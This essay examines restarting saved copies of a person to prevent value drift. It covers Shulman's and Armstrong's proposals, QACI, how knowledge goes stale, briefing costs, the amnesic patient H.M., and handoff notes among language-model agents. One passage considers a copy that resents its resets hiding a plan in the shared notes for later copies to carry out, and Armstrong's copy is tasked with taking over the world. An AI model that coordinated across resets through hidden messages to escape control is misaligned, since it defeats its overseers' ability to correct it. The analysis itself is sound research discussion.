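# Restarting a saved copy of a person: outdated knowledge, the cost of briefing, and updating facts without changing values

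## Why restart a person from a saved state

Restarting from a saved state is a proposed way to keep the values of a copied human mind from changing. Operators run the copy for a short time, discard it, and start the next one from the same saved state. The idea comes from writing about advanced AI. Its appeal is that a copy of someone wise and decent might do an enormous amount of work, or supervise machines that do, while remaining the person everyone agreed to trust.

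The stored state is a *snapshot*, and the moment it records is the *capture date*. An *episode* is one run of a copy, lasting until its operators discard it. A *reset* ends one episode and begins the next from the same snapshot. A computer may run a copy much faster than a brain, so *subjective time*, the time that passes for the copy, can differ greatly from calendar time. At a thousand times human speed, a subjective century takes about five weeks.

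No one has yet made a working copy of a human mind, so claims about how one would behave are based on argument, simple models, or comparisons with human memory, human teams and current language models.

### Two kinds of copy

The snapshot could be either a brain emulation or an imitation. A brain emulation, as Schons uses the term in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, recreates the brain's internal architecture and lets behaviour follow from it. An imitation is a model built to answer new questions as one particular person would, without recreating the brain. Nowadays it is usually a large language model (a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next word). *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) calls every such "digital twin" a lossy representation by design, since no set of data captures a whole person.

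Human emulation is a long way off. The largest brain map so far, by number of neurons, is of a male fruit fly. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) counts over 166,000 neurons in it, while a human brain has 86 billion and nobody can yet map one. Researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons in 2024, but according to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, the model ran at 1/120 of real speed, for about five minutes of biological time, on wiring guessed from a coarse MRI scan. The essay considers the first real human emulation likely within the next few decades.

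Even the virtual fly is less complete than it looks. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a fly-brain model that steers a virtual body towards food and stops to groom, but lists learning and plasticity among the things the model largely lacks. The walking proves little, since a University of Washington team also got a simulated worm nervous system to walk a virtual fly body, as The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports. The missing plasticity matters more here, because a copy that cannot form new memories cannot learn about events after its capture date and would be useless for any question that depends on them.

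Existing imitations of people are better at reproducing conversational manner than values. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, gave a language model ten years of one author's private messages and asked twenty of the author's friends and colleagues to tell the two apart in a text chat. They picked the real person in 13 of 20 rounds, which can't be distinguished from guessing with so few rounds. That is a decent result for conversational manner, but a chat of ten minutes at most is a poor test of what someone cares about. Wellyanto and colleagues also cite a series of 19 survey studies in which imitations built from more than 500 of a person's answers gave responses that correlated with the person's own at only 0.20. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that models filling in personality questionnaires on someone's behalf mostly stayed near the population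 average or the model's own default, with GPT-4 a partial exception. Resetting an imitation like that would preserve roughly the average person's values instead of the trusted person's.

A language model is easy to restart from a saved state because its trained weights ordinarily stay fixed while it runs. Unless a developer adds some form of memory, each new conversation starts from that same state.

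### Drift, and what a reset does about it

People change their minds all the time, and much of that is harmless. Someone who wants patients to recover may favour a drug, then turn against it when trials show that it hurts them. Recovery is a *final* value, something wanted for its own sake; support for the drug is an *instrumental* value, a means that ought to change with the facts. *Value drift* is a change in what a mind ultimately cares about that its earlier self would not accept as a response to new facts. (Whether values and knowledge come apart this cleanly is itself open to doubt.)

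There are several reasons to expect a long-running copy to drift. It may hold great power, and history gives little reason to think that decent people stay decent when they do. It may be bored, lonely, or without an equal who could tell it that its thinking has gone strange. If an emulation's rules for learning differ slightly from those of a real brain, each day of experience could also push it a little further from the person it came from, as a long course of a drug might. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* says that some people's emulations would serve their originals faithfully under almost all circumstances, but still predicts that a one-time upload would drift from the original's state of mind without deliberate countermeasures.

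In *A world of competing human emulations is a world I would actually want to live in*, a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, one participant points out that people usually endorse the way their values have changed. Someone replies that this is to be expected, because the person doing the endorsing has the new values. That seems right as far as it goes. People would approve afterward whether the change was growth or corruption, so their approval can't show which it was. The person who replied could imagine that, after their values had drifted for hundreds of years, their future self would horrify their present one.

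Restarting a copy from a saved state prevents drift in its values from adding up in its own mind across episodes, though the values can still drift within each one. Suppose they change at random, a little each hour. Their typical distance from the starting point then grows with the square root of the time. Ten years at 2,000 working hours a year make 20,000 hours, or 2,500 episodes of eight hours, so one unbroken run would typically end about 50 times further from the start than a single episode does. If something pushes the values steadily in one direction, as holding power might, the ratio is 2,500. Nobody knows the hourly rate of drift for an emulated person, so these ratios don't show that either arrangement is safe. Still, it is easier to believe that a stable adult in calm surroundings will keep the same values until evening than for a thousand years.

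### Shulman's replaceable workers

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) gives an economic reason for restarting a person from a saved state. People work far better at some hours than at others. An employer who regularly saved an emulated worker's state could choose the best moment, when the worker was rested and undistracted, start a fresh copy from it for every short task, and delete the copy when the task was done. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on jobs that take less than an hour or so. For longer jobs, the employer could save a new state after the copy had learned the necessary material.

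Restarting saved emulations would also supply workers with known motives. Every copy starts in the same state, with the same loyalties, so operators could put some copies through psychological tests and staged temptations, monitor the software as it ran, and apply what they learned to the others. Experience makes copies diverge, which undermines this inference. The copies therefore agree in advance to be deleted after a limited time and replaced with fresh ones, "preventing ideological drift". Shulman uses the term "superorganism" for a group of related emulations willing to sacrifice themselves in this way.

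Much depends on that agreement. Shulman's case for it draws on the philosopher Derek Parfit, who held that psychological connection and continuity are what matter in survival, whatever one says about identity. On this view, losing a copy that started last night might be no worse than waking with no memory of a party. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as a soldier accepts the risk of death. Shulman also cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys the body and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere. But that duplicate remembers everything up to the destruction, while a discarded copy leaves behind only other copies, who remember nothing of its time running. Shulman notes this difference, which makes the survey rather weak support.

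Forgetting can also be useful. Two states that distrust each other could admit each other's inspectors more easily if the inspectors were regularly reset to a saved state and so carried no secrets home. But a reset preserves a person's values whether they are good or bad. Shulman imagines billions of copies staffing an ideologically uniform army, bureaucracy and police force, which might uphold a liberal constitution or an "appalling and permanent totalitarianism". Which of these they uphold depends on who was saved and who controls the restarts.

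### Gandhi-Einstein and the library

Stuart Armstrong, an AI risk researcher, proposed a starker version in 2011. He suggested finding a scientist who is both brilliant and deeply ethical, a "Gandhi-Einstein", and emulating that person at very high speed, with the mission of taking over the world and making it benign. The emulation would be reset to its initial state after every hour of subjective time. Each copy could leave information for its successor, but only as a virtual book or library.

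Shulman's copies mostly do short, separate jobs, but Armstrong's copy must work on one vast project in hourly pieces, so its progress has to be recorded in the library. An hour is very little time to read earlier work, think of something new and write it down, and as the library grows, reading could take up the whole hour. A subjective week would give the copy more time to work but also more room to drift. Using a small community of scholars, all reset together, would address a separate objection, that a researcher without colleagues does poor research.

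Each reset also erases the copy's memory but not the library, so a copy that came to resent its situation could hide a plan in its notes for a later copy to carry out. One can choose a person who accepts the arrangement and is likely to keep accepting it for at least an hour, but the risk accumulates over many episodes. If each hourly episode had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of rebellion, the chance of at least one rebellion in 10,000 episodes, or about fourteen months of subjective time, would be 63 per cent. The reset would still offer some protection, because the next copy of Gandhi-Einstein would start out as loyal as ever, and the rebellious copy would have to persuade it through the notes alone.

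### A past person who answers every question afresh

The question-answer counterfactual interval, or QACI, turns much the same arrangement into a formal definition of an AI's goal. A user's computer generates a large file of random data, a gigabyte in one version, which serves as the "question". The user thinks for a day and sends back an answer. The rest of the AI starts up only after that, with a goal that depends on what the user would have answered if the file had held some other text. The random data are so unlikely to occur anywhere else that they identify the one place in history where the AI should imagine the substitution.

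Suppose the substituted text is a request for a precise statement of human values. In the hypothetical, the user works on it for a day and makes some progress. The user's answer can then become the question for another hypothetical day. That day begins on the same morning with the same person, who has no memory of the first attempt. This repeats until the user answers that the job is finished and supplies a piece of mathematics for the AI to act on. The AI may simulate these days in detail or estimate how they would go. It cannot change the person it is consulting, because the user's day came before the AI started work.

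The capture date is therefore that morning, the episode lasts a day, and the gigabyte serves the same purpose as Armstrong's library. It also has the same weakness. Over millions of links, a strange but catching idea could spread from note to note, or someone could pass on nonsense by accident, for example after knocking a cup onto the keyboard. Putting slightly different versions of each question to a thousand hypothetical users and discarding garbled replies would deal with such accidents. It is less clear that this would stop a strange idea, because all thousand users might adopt it.

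The user's ignorance of later events matters more for some questions than for others. Someone working out a definition of human values may need little news. If the AI instead consults the user about each decision as it comes up, somebody has to explain the current state of the world to a person who still thinks it is the morning their state was saved.

### The price

Restarting a person from a saved state undoes any drift in their values since the save, but it also erases everything they learned in that time. Each restart therefore begins with the same values and the same gaps in knowledge.

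Suppose a woman's snapshot is taken in January 2030 and an institution consults copies of her in 2040. Every copy wakes up believing that it is January 2030. It has missed ten years of elections, laws, discoveries and deaths, and it does not know which of its confident beliefs have become false. This gap between what the snapshot believes and what is true or needed now is its *staleness*. At a thousand times human speed, an episode of eight subjective hours lasts 29 seconds of calendar time, so the world hardly changes while a copy works, but a copy that starts in 2041 has eleven years to catch up on.

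Before she can give useful advice, someone has to tell her what she needs to know. That information is the *briefing*, and the fraction of the episode left for the task is the *useful share*. In an eight-hour episode, a two-hour briefing leaves six hours for the task, a useful share of 75 per cent. After the reset, the next copy needs the same two-hour briefing, plus time to learn anything the previous copy found out that is relevant to its work.

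The institution might save a copy just after it has absorbed the briefing and start later episodes from this *briefed copy*. When the briefed copy's information gets old, a *refresh* replaces it with a newly briefed one made from the original 2030 snapshot. If the woman is still alive, the institution could instead *re-capture* her by taking a new snapshot in 2040. A copy started from the new snapshot would need much less briefing, but it would also carry any changes in her values over those ten years.

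## What goes out of date, and how fast

The woman saved in January 2030 would wake in 2040 with some beliefs that had become false. The country has a new head of government, a company she trusts has gone bankrupt, and doctors have dropped a treatment she would recommend. She would have no beliefs at all about things that are new, such as a disease that nobody had in 2030.

Her skills age too. She may be unable to make a computer do what she wants because nobody runs the programs she learned. She can often learn a changed fact from one sentence, but she needs practice to learn a new tool. Language and manners usually change more slowly, but an adviser can still do harm by using a word that was neutral in 2030 and has since become an insult.

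Her knowledge of her own life also goes out of date. Her parents may have died. The living woman, now ten years older, may disagree with her about the question being discussed. Operators might leave all this out of the briefing as irrelevant to the task, but she is likely to ask, and each copy told of a death will be hearing of it for the first time.

She also knows nothing about the project she is working on, including what earlier copies tried, what they decided, and what they promised to whom. She could not find this in a newspaper or encyclopedia.

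### Errors and gaps

A gap that she knows about is usually easy to fill. Suppose a hospital asks her in 2040 to choose between two drugs. If she has never heard of one of them, she will ask about it. But if she knows both, and the older one has since turned out to damage the heart, she has no reason to ask. She will recommend it as confidently as she would have in 2030, and the people consulting her may not catch the mistake because they trust her judgement.

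Chatbots already give outdated answers. In *A Literary Analysis of “Lena” from an AI Perspective*, Mercator (2023) describes a friend who asked Snapchat's chatbot who ruled England. It named Elizabeth II, who had died in September 2022, after the chatbot's training data ended.

Telling a copy today's date takes one sentence and turns many unnoticed errors into known gaps. Once the woman knows it is 2040, she can guess that the head of government has changed, even if she can't guess who it is now. The date helps less with the drug. Most drugs that were safe in 2030 will still be safe, so she could reasonably but wrongly go on trusting this one.

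### A man who stayed in 1953

Henry Molaison, whom scientists called H.M. during his lifetime, is the closest natural equivalent to an outdated saved copy of a person. In September 1953, when he was 27, the surgeon William Scoville removed tissue from the inner side of both his temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus, to treat severe epilepsy. The seizures became less frequent, but Molaison almost entirely lost the ability to form lasting new memories of facts and events. His intelligence survived the operation. Scoville and Milner (1957), in *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions*, give his IQ as 104 just before it and 112 in 1955.

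At that examination, in April 1955, he gave the date as March 1953 and his age as 27, though he was 29. After his family moved a few blocks along the same street, he still remembered the old address perfectly but could not learn the new one, even after ten months. He had also forgotten much of the three years before the operation, including the death of a favourite uncle, so his knowledge did not stop at a clear date. A working emulation's knowledge should have a clearer cutoff, because it would remember the day before its capture as well as anyone remembers yesterday.

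H.M. did not get much better at keeping track of time. In *Further Analysis of the Hippocampal Amnesic Syndrome*, Milner, Corkin and Teuber (1968) report that he always underestimated his age and could only guess wildly at the date, though he used the weather as a clue to the season. When they drove him home from Boston in 1966 and asked him the way, he promptly directed them to the street where he had lived before his operation. He found it familiar but admitted that it was the wrong address, and they had to telephone his mother.

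That admission was typical of him. Suzanne Corkin, who studied him for almost fifty years, said in a radio interview carried by WFDD that he knew his memory was bad, and that when he couldn't answer a question he said so rather than making something up. A copy that nobody had briefed would lack this caution, because its memory would seem to it to be working perfectly.

He did learn some news, mostly news he encountered repeatedly. When shown a Kennedy half-dollar in 1968, he knew that Kennedy had been president and had been assassinated. He couldn't name the successor, but worked out from what he already knew that it must have been the vice-president, "because that's the law". *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia II* reproduces a 1970 conversation in which he knew that Americans had gone to fight in Vietnam but could not say when. From many reruns of the television comedy *All in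 the Family*, he learned that Archie Bunker called his son-in-law Meathead.

*Evidence for Semantic Learning in Profound Amnesia* (O'Kane, Kensinger and Corkin, 2004) tested how much he had learned after half a century. He was shown pairs of names, one famous and one from a telephone book. He picked the famous one 88 per cent of the time for people who had become famous after his operation, almost as often as for earlier celebrities. But he could give identifying details for only about a third of the later names he recognised, and some of what he said was wrong; for example, he thought John Glenn, the first American to orbit the Earth, had landed on the Moon.

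The gap is starker in his crosswords. H.M. solved crosswords every day for pleasure, so Skotko, Kensinger and colleagues (2004) wrote some for him in *Puzzling Thoughts for H.M.* He filled in 86 per cent of a puzzle about things from before 1953, close to the 90 per cent that healthy people of his age managed at their first attempt. On a puzzle about later things he got 22 per cent against their 66, and all his correct answers came from a few old clues that the researchers had mixed in. He did better when a clue about something new had an answer he already knew, such as a clue about the Salk vaccine whose answer was polio. Over five days of repeating a puzzle of this kind and correcting his answers, he improved from about 20 per cent to 45, but six months later his score had fallen back to where it started.

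The amnesic patient H.M. learned almost no facts that were unrelated to what he already knew. *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus* (Duff, Covington and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier attempt to teach him eight rare words, such as "quotidian" and "manumit". Healthy volunteers needed about seven rounds. He learned none of the words, and the experimenters estimated that he would have needed 335 rounds. Because his brain was damaged, this is weak evidence about how a healthy copy would learn. Still, it suggests that a copy will learn a new fact about something it already knows more easily than it will learn about something unlike anything it remembers.

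He retained little news of his own family. In 1966 he visited his mother in hospital three times within a week. Afterwards he remembered none of the visits and had only an uneasy feeling that something might be wrong with one of his parents, which was gone by the next day. His father died suddenly in December 1967, and two months later he seemed dimly aware of the death. According to VICE's *The Man with the Thirty Second Memory*, he carried a note in his pocket that read "Dad's dead".

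Molaison forgot most of what people told him as soon as his attention moved on, whereas a restarted copy could remember its briefing for the whole episode. But the little he did learn stayed with him for years. A reset erases everything a copy has learned since it was saved, so an unbriefed copy would know even less about the intervening years than he did.

### A rate of decay

The simplest way to estimate how fast knowledge goes out of date is to assume that every fact has the same chance of changing each year, regardless of its age or whether other facts change. If facts change at a rate λ per year, the share that still holds after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*), and half have changed after about 0.693/λ years.

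Nobody has measured λ for everything a person believes, but medicine offers a rough substitute. A systematic review gathers the trials of a treatment and summarises their results. In *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?*, Shojania, Sampson and colleagues (2007) examined when new evidence made updates necessary for 100 good reviews published between 1995 and 2005. Reasons for an update included a main result gaining or losing statistical significance, the estimated effect changing by at least half, or the discovery of a new harm. The median time from publication to such a signal was 5.5 years (95 per cent confidence interval 4.6 to 7.6 years).

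A half-life of 5.5 years makes λ about 0.126 a year. If the woman's knowledge decayed at that rate, about 28 per cent of it would still hold after ten years.

| Years since capture | Half-life 4.6 years | Half-life 5.5 years | Half-life 7.6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 88% | 91% |
| 2 | 74% | 78% | 83% |
| 5 | 47% | 53% | 63% |
| 10 | 22% | 28% | 40% |
| 20 | 5% | 8% | 16% |

The formula fits the early years after publication quite well. It predicts that 22 per cent of reviews will need an update within two years, and the actual figure was 23. But the comparison should start when the search for trials ends, because a review's knowledge stops then, just as a snapshot's stops at the capture date. By the time they were published, 7 per cent of the reviews were already out of date. Counted from the end of the search, only 11 per cent needed an update within two years. If searching and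 publishing were, say, a year and a half apart, the half-life would be seven years and 37 per cent of the reviews would survive ten years. A review that needs an update isn't necessarily false, either. So 28 per cent is probably too low, even for medicine.

Facts also change at very different rates. Reviews on heart disease went out of date at 2.7 times the rate of the others, and outside medicine the range is far wider, from the price of bread to the multiplication table. These differences affect how much of a person's knowledge lasts. Suppose half of what the woman knows never changes and the other half changes at 25 per cent a year. The average rate at the start is then 12.5 per cent, almost the same as before, but after ten years 54 per cent of her knowledge still holds, nearly all of it from the half that never changes.

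Facts often change together rather than independently. One election can replace the ministers, their policy, and the official the copy would have phoned, and a war can change much more. A copy might be nearly up to date after ten quiet years but useless after one year of upheaval, so operators can't tell much about a particular snapshot from the average share of facts that go out of date. This also makes some updates easy, because a copy that hears about the election can work out many of the other changes itself.

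The share of facts that still hold also doesn't measure how good her advice will be. If a recommendation depends on five facts all being true, and each changes independently at 0.126 a year, the chance that all five still hold after two years is e^(−5 × 0.126 × 2), which is again 28 per cent. Her advice can therefore become unreliable much faster than her knowledge as a whole, though less so if the five facts tend to change together. Some errors also matter more than others, and she could be right about 99 things in 100 but wrong about which neighbouring country has become an enemy. The formula also leaves out everything new since 2030, because it only counts what she already believed.

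### "Lena"

The fullest account of a saved copy of a person going out of date is a short story, "Lena" (2021), by qntm. It is written as an encyclopedia article about MMAcevedo, the first human brain scan that a computer can run. The scan is of Miguel Acevedo Álvarez, a neurology graduate. Its knowledge ends in 2031, but people keep using it for decades.

From the early 2060s the image gets worse at its work. The story's name for this is "context drift": technology, politics and society have moved on, and the image knows nothing of it. By 2075 its English and Spanish have aged as well, so users have to give it instructions in the language of its own time. If the languages drift further still, they will have to explain tasks in pictures. Users also tell the image that the year is 2033 and that the real Acevedo is still alive, because, as Mercator recounts, the truth harms its mental health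 and could turn it against them. (Lying to a copy in its briefing raises problems of its own.)

In the story, the image's performance takes about thirty years to drop, but at the rate taken from medical reviews, only about 2 per cent of its facts would still hold by then. The story's timetable could be right for work that needs general intelligence and little up-to-date knowledge, but it would be far too long for an adviser on medicine or foreign policy.

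Language seems to age too. Someone who had slept from 1982 until now would have to learn quite a few words but could follow most conversations. Mercator had not seen language drift in chatbots, though he expected a model trained only on seventeenth-century books to have trouble with modern English. Such trouble is much more likely after four centuries than after four decades.

### Two clocks

A snapshot's knowledge of the world goes out of date as calendar time passes. Its knowledge of the project goes out of date with the subjective time copies spend working, because each hour of work adds to the project's record. The two kinds of time pass at the same rate for a copy running at human speed, but a fast copy can do many hours of work in one calendar hour.

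At a thousand times human speed, a single line of copies, each starting when the last one stops, completes 3,000 eight-hour episodes per calendar day. If each copy leaves one page of notes, the last copy of the day starts with almost 3,000 pages of project history that it doesn't remember writing. Over the same day, at the medical rate, about one in 2,900 of its facts about the outside world changes. Running several lines side by side would produce more notes per day, but outside facts would change at the same rate.

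An institution that runs one eight-hour episode a day at human speed needs more than eight years to get through 3,000 episodes. By then, at the same rate of change, almost two-thirds of the facts have changed, so its copies mainly need news. The fast copies, by contrast, mainly need to know what their predecessors did. They could not get this from more recent knowledge of the world, or even from a new snapshot of the living woman, unless she had been following the project herself.

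The project's language can also change much faster than the language outside it. Every copy starts out speaking the English of January 2030, but the copies will coin abbreviations and names for their ideas, as any research group does. A copy started on the afternoon of the project's first day could already find the notes hard to follow.

The rate of change might also differ from the past. The medical rate comes from a time when human researchers ran trials on human patients, which takes years. If fast copies did much of the world's research, some facts would change sooner in calendar time, and a snapshot would go out of date faster than past experience suggests. Other facts would still take time to change, because they depend on patients recovering, crops growing or elections being held.

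Most of the record's 3,000 pages might describe ideas that failed. A good summary could leave out the details, but it must still mention the failures, because an idea that attracted one copy will probably attract the next. Without a warning, successive copies could spend the day rediscovering that the same idea doesn't work.

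## What a briefing costs

The woman saved in January 2030 has to catch up on both the world and the project before she can be useful in 2040, and the time this takes comes out of her episode. Here is one way operators might divide the two-hour briefing from the earlier example, though the times are guesses.

| Stage | What she does | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Orientation | Learns that she is a copy, that it is 2040, and how long she will run | 10 |
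| Personal news | Learns what has happened to her family, and takes it in | 20 |
| World news | Reads about what has changed since 2030 | 30 |
| Project history | Reads what earlier copies tried, decided and promised | 35 |
| Task | Reads today's question and the documents it depends on | 10 |
| Check | Explains the briefing back and corrects her mistakes | 15 |

Orientation can be short if she agreed to the arrangement before she was scanned. She will remember going in for the scan and will half expect to wake up as a copy. Someone who did not expect this might be too shocked to do any work that day.

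Personal news is the hardest part to plan for. If her father died in 2036, nobody knows how long each copy would need after hearing the news to think clearly about a choice between two drugs. Twenty minutes is probably optimistic, but even that adds up to about 1,200 hours of fresh grief over ten years of daily episodes, which is a reason to dislike the arrangement apart from the lost work. She could leave instructions before her capture about what to tell her and how. Operators could also wait until the end of the episode to tell her, but if she asks about her father in the morning, she will guess most of it from an evasive answer.

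In half an hour she can read about 7,000 words of world news, or 700 for each year she missed. That might cover the elections, wars and new diseases, but not also everything that has changed in medicine. Somebody has to choose the news to suit her task, which means guessing which of her old beliefs she will rely on. The check at the end matters because she may read a correction and then go back to what she has believed for years.

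A fast copy also can't easily ask a living person to explain something. At a thousand times human speed, a thirty-second answer takes more than eight subjective hours, so her whole episode would be over before she heard all of it. The operators would have to write the briefing down, let another copy deliver it, or pause her while they answer, which takes calendar time but none of her subjective time.

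### The useful share

If the briefing takes *b* hours and the episode lasts *T* hours, the useful share of the episode is 1 − *b*/*T*. If *b* equals *T*, the copy has no time left to work before its operators discard it. The useful share measures only time, so a copy with 75 per cent of its day left can still waste all of it if the briefing omitted an essential fact.

Reading speed limits how much fits into *b*. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, or about 14,300 an hour. Most people read between 175 and 300 words a minute. Speed reading would not help much, because people who read much faster than this miss much of the meaning.

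She may read a briefing more slowly than this, since she has to remember and use what she reads. An older theory by the reading researcher Ronald Carver held that people read in separate "gears", at 200 words a minute to learn a text and 138 to memorise it. Brysbaert found no evidence for these gears, apart from the difference between reading and scanning. Still, anyone who has to act on a document will probably read parts of it twice.

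### When the notes fill the day

Suppose the briefing consists only of notes from earlier copies. Every copy runs for one eight-hour episode, reads all the notes so far, and leaves a 1,000-word note of its own. Each note takes 4.2 minutes to read, so the eleventh copy spends 42 minutes reading, and the 58th spends half its episode. After 114 episodes, reading the notes takes all eight hours. At a thousand times human speed, an episode lasts 29 seconds, so the project reaches this point after 55 minutes of calendar time.

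At slower reading speeds, the notes would fill the day sooner, after 96 episodes at 200 words a minute and 66 at 138. If the other 85 minutes of the briefing are included, only 94 notes would fill the day at the average reading speed.

If each note takes *a* hours to read, the copies get roughly *T*²/(2*a*) hours of useful time in total before they get stuck. For eight-hour episodes this comes to about 460 hours, or 57 working days. Doubling the episode length *T* would quadruple the useful time, provided the notes stayed the same length. For the hourly resets in Armstrong's Gandhi-Einstein proposal, the total is only about seven hours. The emulation would get stuck after fourteen episodes, less than a minute after its operators switched it on.

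No sensible institution would make every copy read everything. The calculation shows that this rule fails so quickly that the copies need a different one almost from the start.

### Must the useful share fall to zero?

A commenter on the Gandhi-Einstein proposal argued that if each copy can pass on information, the copies will end up either useless or unsafe. Later copies would have to spend more and more time absorbing the information, until they had no time left for anything else. Operators could lengthen the episodes, but the longer a copy runs, the more likely it is to stop accepting the reset.

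The argument assumes that the information copies need keeps growing without limit, that nobody can condense it much, and that the episode length stays fixed. It also relies on the unstated assumption that each copy needs all of that information.

Whether the necessary background keeps growing depends on the work. In mathematics, a copy can use a result without reading how an earlier copy proved it. In a hospital, this year's decision about a drug may replace last year's, so nobody needs the old one. If the background started at 1,000 words and grew only with the square root of the number of episodes, reading it would fill the day after about 13,000 episodes instead of 114. A fast copy would still reach that point in a little over four days of calendar time, so a long project needs the background to level off or the copies to stop reading all of it.

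Human science is a kind of test case, since every scientist is born knowing nothing and has a limited lifetime in which to learn and then contribute. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*, Jones (2008) looked for signs that learning was taking up more of that lifetime. Using American patents from 1975 to 1999 and the birth dates of about 55,000 inventors, Jones found that the age at first invention rose by 0.66 years per decade. The average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33. Inventors working alone also became less likely to change fields between patents, which Jones reads as specialisation increasing by about 6 per cent a decade.

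*Age and Great Invention* (Jones, 2010) likewise concludes that innovators are productive over a narrowing part of their lives. That is much like a shrinking useful share, but it shrinks slowly. For a career from age 29 to 65, losing 0.66 years per decade shortens working time by less than 2 per cent each decade.

Part of that adjustment came from studying for longer, which copies with a fixed episode length can't do. Jones's comparison between fields is more encouraging for them. Jones roughly measured how much knowledge an invention rests on by counting the patents it cited, the patents those cited, and so on. Inventors in fields with more knowledge behind them still made their first invention at about 29, but they worked in larger teams and specialised more. This is consistent with specialisation absorbing the extra knowledge, but doesn't prove it, because other things also affect team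 size.

Copies of one person could specialise too, by reading different notes each morning. If ten groups of copies each read only their own group's notes, the project could hold about 1,140 notes before any group ran out of time. With a fixed number of groups, the project would still come to a standstill eventually. But if the work can keep being divided among new groups, so that no group's file ever exceeds 30,000 words, the reading never takes much more than two hours.

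### Work in small pieces

The research organisation Ought tried something close to this with people in 2018. In its Relay experiment, programmers took ten-minute turns working on a mathematical puzzle, each handing the code and a shared document to someone who had seen none of the earlier work. 98 people signed up and made 281 attempts at 40 puzzles, of which they solved four.

This is less damning than it sounds, because the average puzzle got only seven turns, or 70 minutes of work, and a puzzle would have taken one person 20 to 90 minutes. Some participants couldn't have solved the puzzles alone either. There was also no proper comparison with people working in the usual way.

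The failures are more informative than the score. One participant described opening a ten-page document that listed every earlier attempt but gave no clear next step. In a few cases, that participant spent the whole ten minutes reading the problem and the earlier attempts, which left no time to work on a solution. The longest relay had 41 turns and probably failed because of a single wrong line of code, which remained to the end because it was so hard to find in ten minutes.

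Turns went better when the previous player had left a small job that made sense by itself, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. Ought also found it useful for players to spend part of their turn preparing the next one, for instance by restating the problem more simply. Players usually needed several attempts to learn this, because they had to stop trying to make as much progress as possible themselves.

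Splitting the work also takes extra time. In a related experiment called Mosaic, Ought had participants break reading-comprehension questions into small parts and answer them separately, mostly with 90 seconds for each part. Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours this way, which is at least six times as long.

Copies of one person should do better than Ought's volunteers. They all have the same skills and know their own note-taking habits, and the person could practise the method before the capture date so that every copy would start out good at it. But the copies would all tend to overlook the same mistakes.

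Language models now provide much larger examples. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in a post quoted by VentureBeat that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". In early 2026, Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* described how 16 Claude agents wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run. The work took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions. In each session, the agent started with no context and spent "significant time orienting itself", so Carlini told the agents to keep files recording their progress. Their 100,000-line compiler could compile the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system.

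So a chain of episodes can go far beyond 114 without slowing to a stop. The sessions took in 2 billion tokens (pieces of text about the size of a short word) and wrote 140 million, a ratio of about 14 to 1. That ratio suggests how much reading this kind of work involves, but it doesn't measure the useful share, because much of what a programmer reads is part of the job.

Carlini's agents had help that many copies would lack. The unfinished code was a record of earlier work, and automatic tests showed what was still broken. While hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one. Compiling the Linux kernel was a single task, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's changes. They made progress again after Carlini used an existing compiler for most of the files, which let each agent look for errors in different files. A copy of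 a woman who advises on foreign policy would have no existing correct answer to check her work against.

### Shorter notes and what they lose

If copies can't read everything, someone can write them a summary. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) measured what a summary saves and what it loses. They had a language model start fixing faults in real software, interrupted it at 181 points across 75 tasks, and gave the unfinished work to a successor. Every successor got the same files, either alone or with the full log of the predecessor's actions, a free-form summary, or a structured note with fixed headings for things like what had changed and what was still uncertain. They tested three different models as successors, for a total of 2,172 runs.

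All three kinds of record cut the median number of steps by 20 to 59 per cent compared with having only the files. When Qwen, one of the models, took over its own earlier work, it needed 99 steps with the files alone, 53 with a summary and 41 with the full log.

The full log and the notes differ far more in length than in the number of steps they save. The log added about 80,000 characters to what the successor read first, and the notes added less than 3,000. A person reading English at average speed would need nearly an hour for the log and about two minutes for the notes. Depending on the model, the notes gave between roughly a third and four-fifths of the log's saving in steps. Given that difference in length, an institution would nearly always choose the notes.

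The notes did less to improve the models' chance of finishing the task correctly. The full log raised that chance by 6 to 15 percentage points for all three models, but notes clearly helped only Devstral, which did worst with the files alone. For the other two, the gains from notes were too small to distinguish from random variation, although Qwen did only about one point worse with a summary than with the log. When the third model, Gemma, had to finish incomplete work, notes slightly lowered its success rate. KC and Budathoki point out that a note can omit crucial evidence and that a successor can trust its predecessor's interpretation too much.

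Successors with only the files had the most trouble when the predecessor had already run a test, seen it fail and begun to respond. They could not see what had failed or why the code had changed. This is further evidence that even a short project summary needs to include failures.

A summary can also preserve a decision but lose the reason for it. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) proposes research records that AI agents maintain. An agent that rereads such a record can see what it contains but not why an earlier session arranged it that way, so it may file the same kind of thing differently or enter it twice. Under the proposal, the agent therefore logs a few lines of reasons in each session. A copy of the woman would have a similar problem if she read that her predecessors had rejected a plan but not why. She couldn't tell whether the objection still applied, so she would have to either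 accept their verdict or work it out again.

*Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) describes a test with two nearly identical pieces of software, only one of which a team had approved. Without a record of the decision, new sessions repeated the mistake of using the other one every time. With a one-sentence record, they never did, and this held for both a strong model and a weaker one. The test's design nearly guaranteed this result, since no model, however capable, could work out the team's choice from the code. But projects contain many arbitrary decisions like this, and whoever writes the summary has to recognise which ones will matter.

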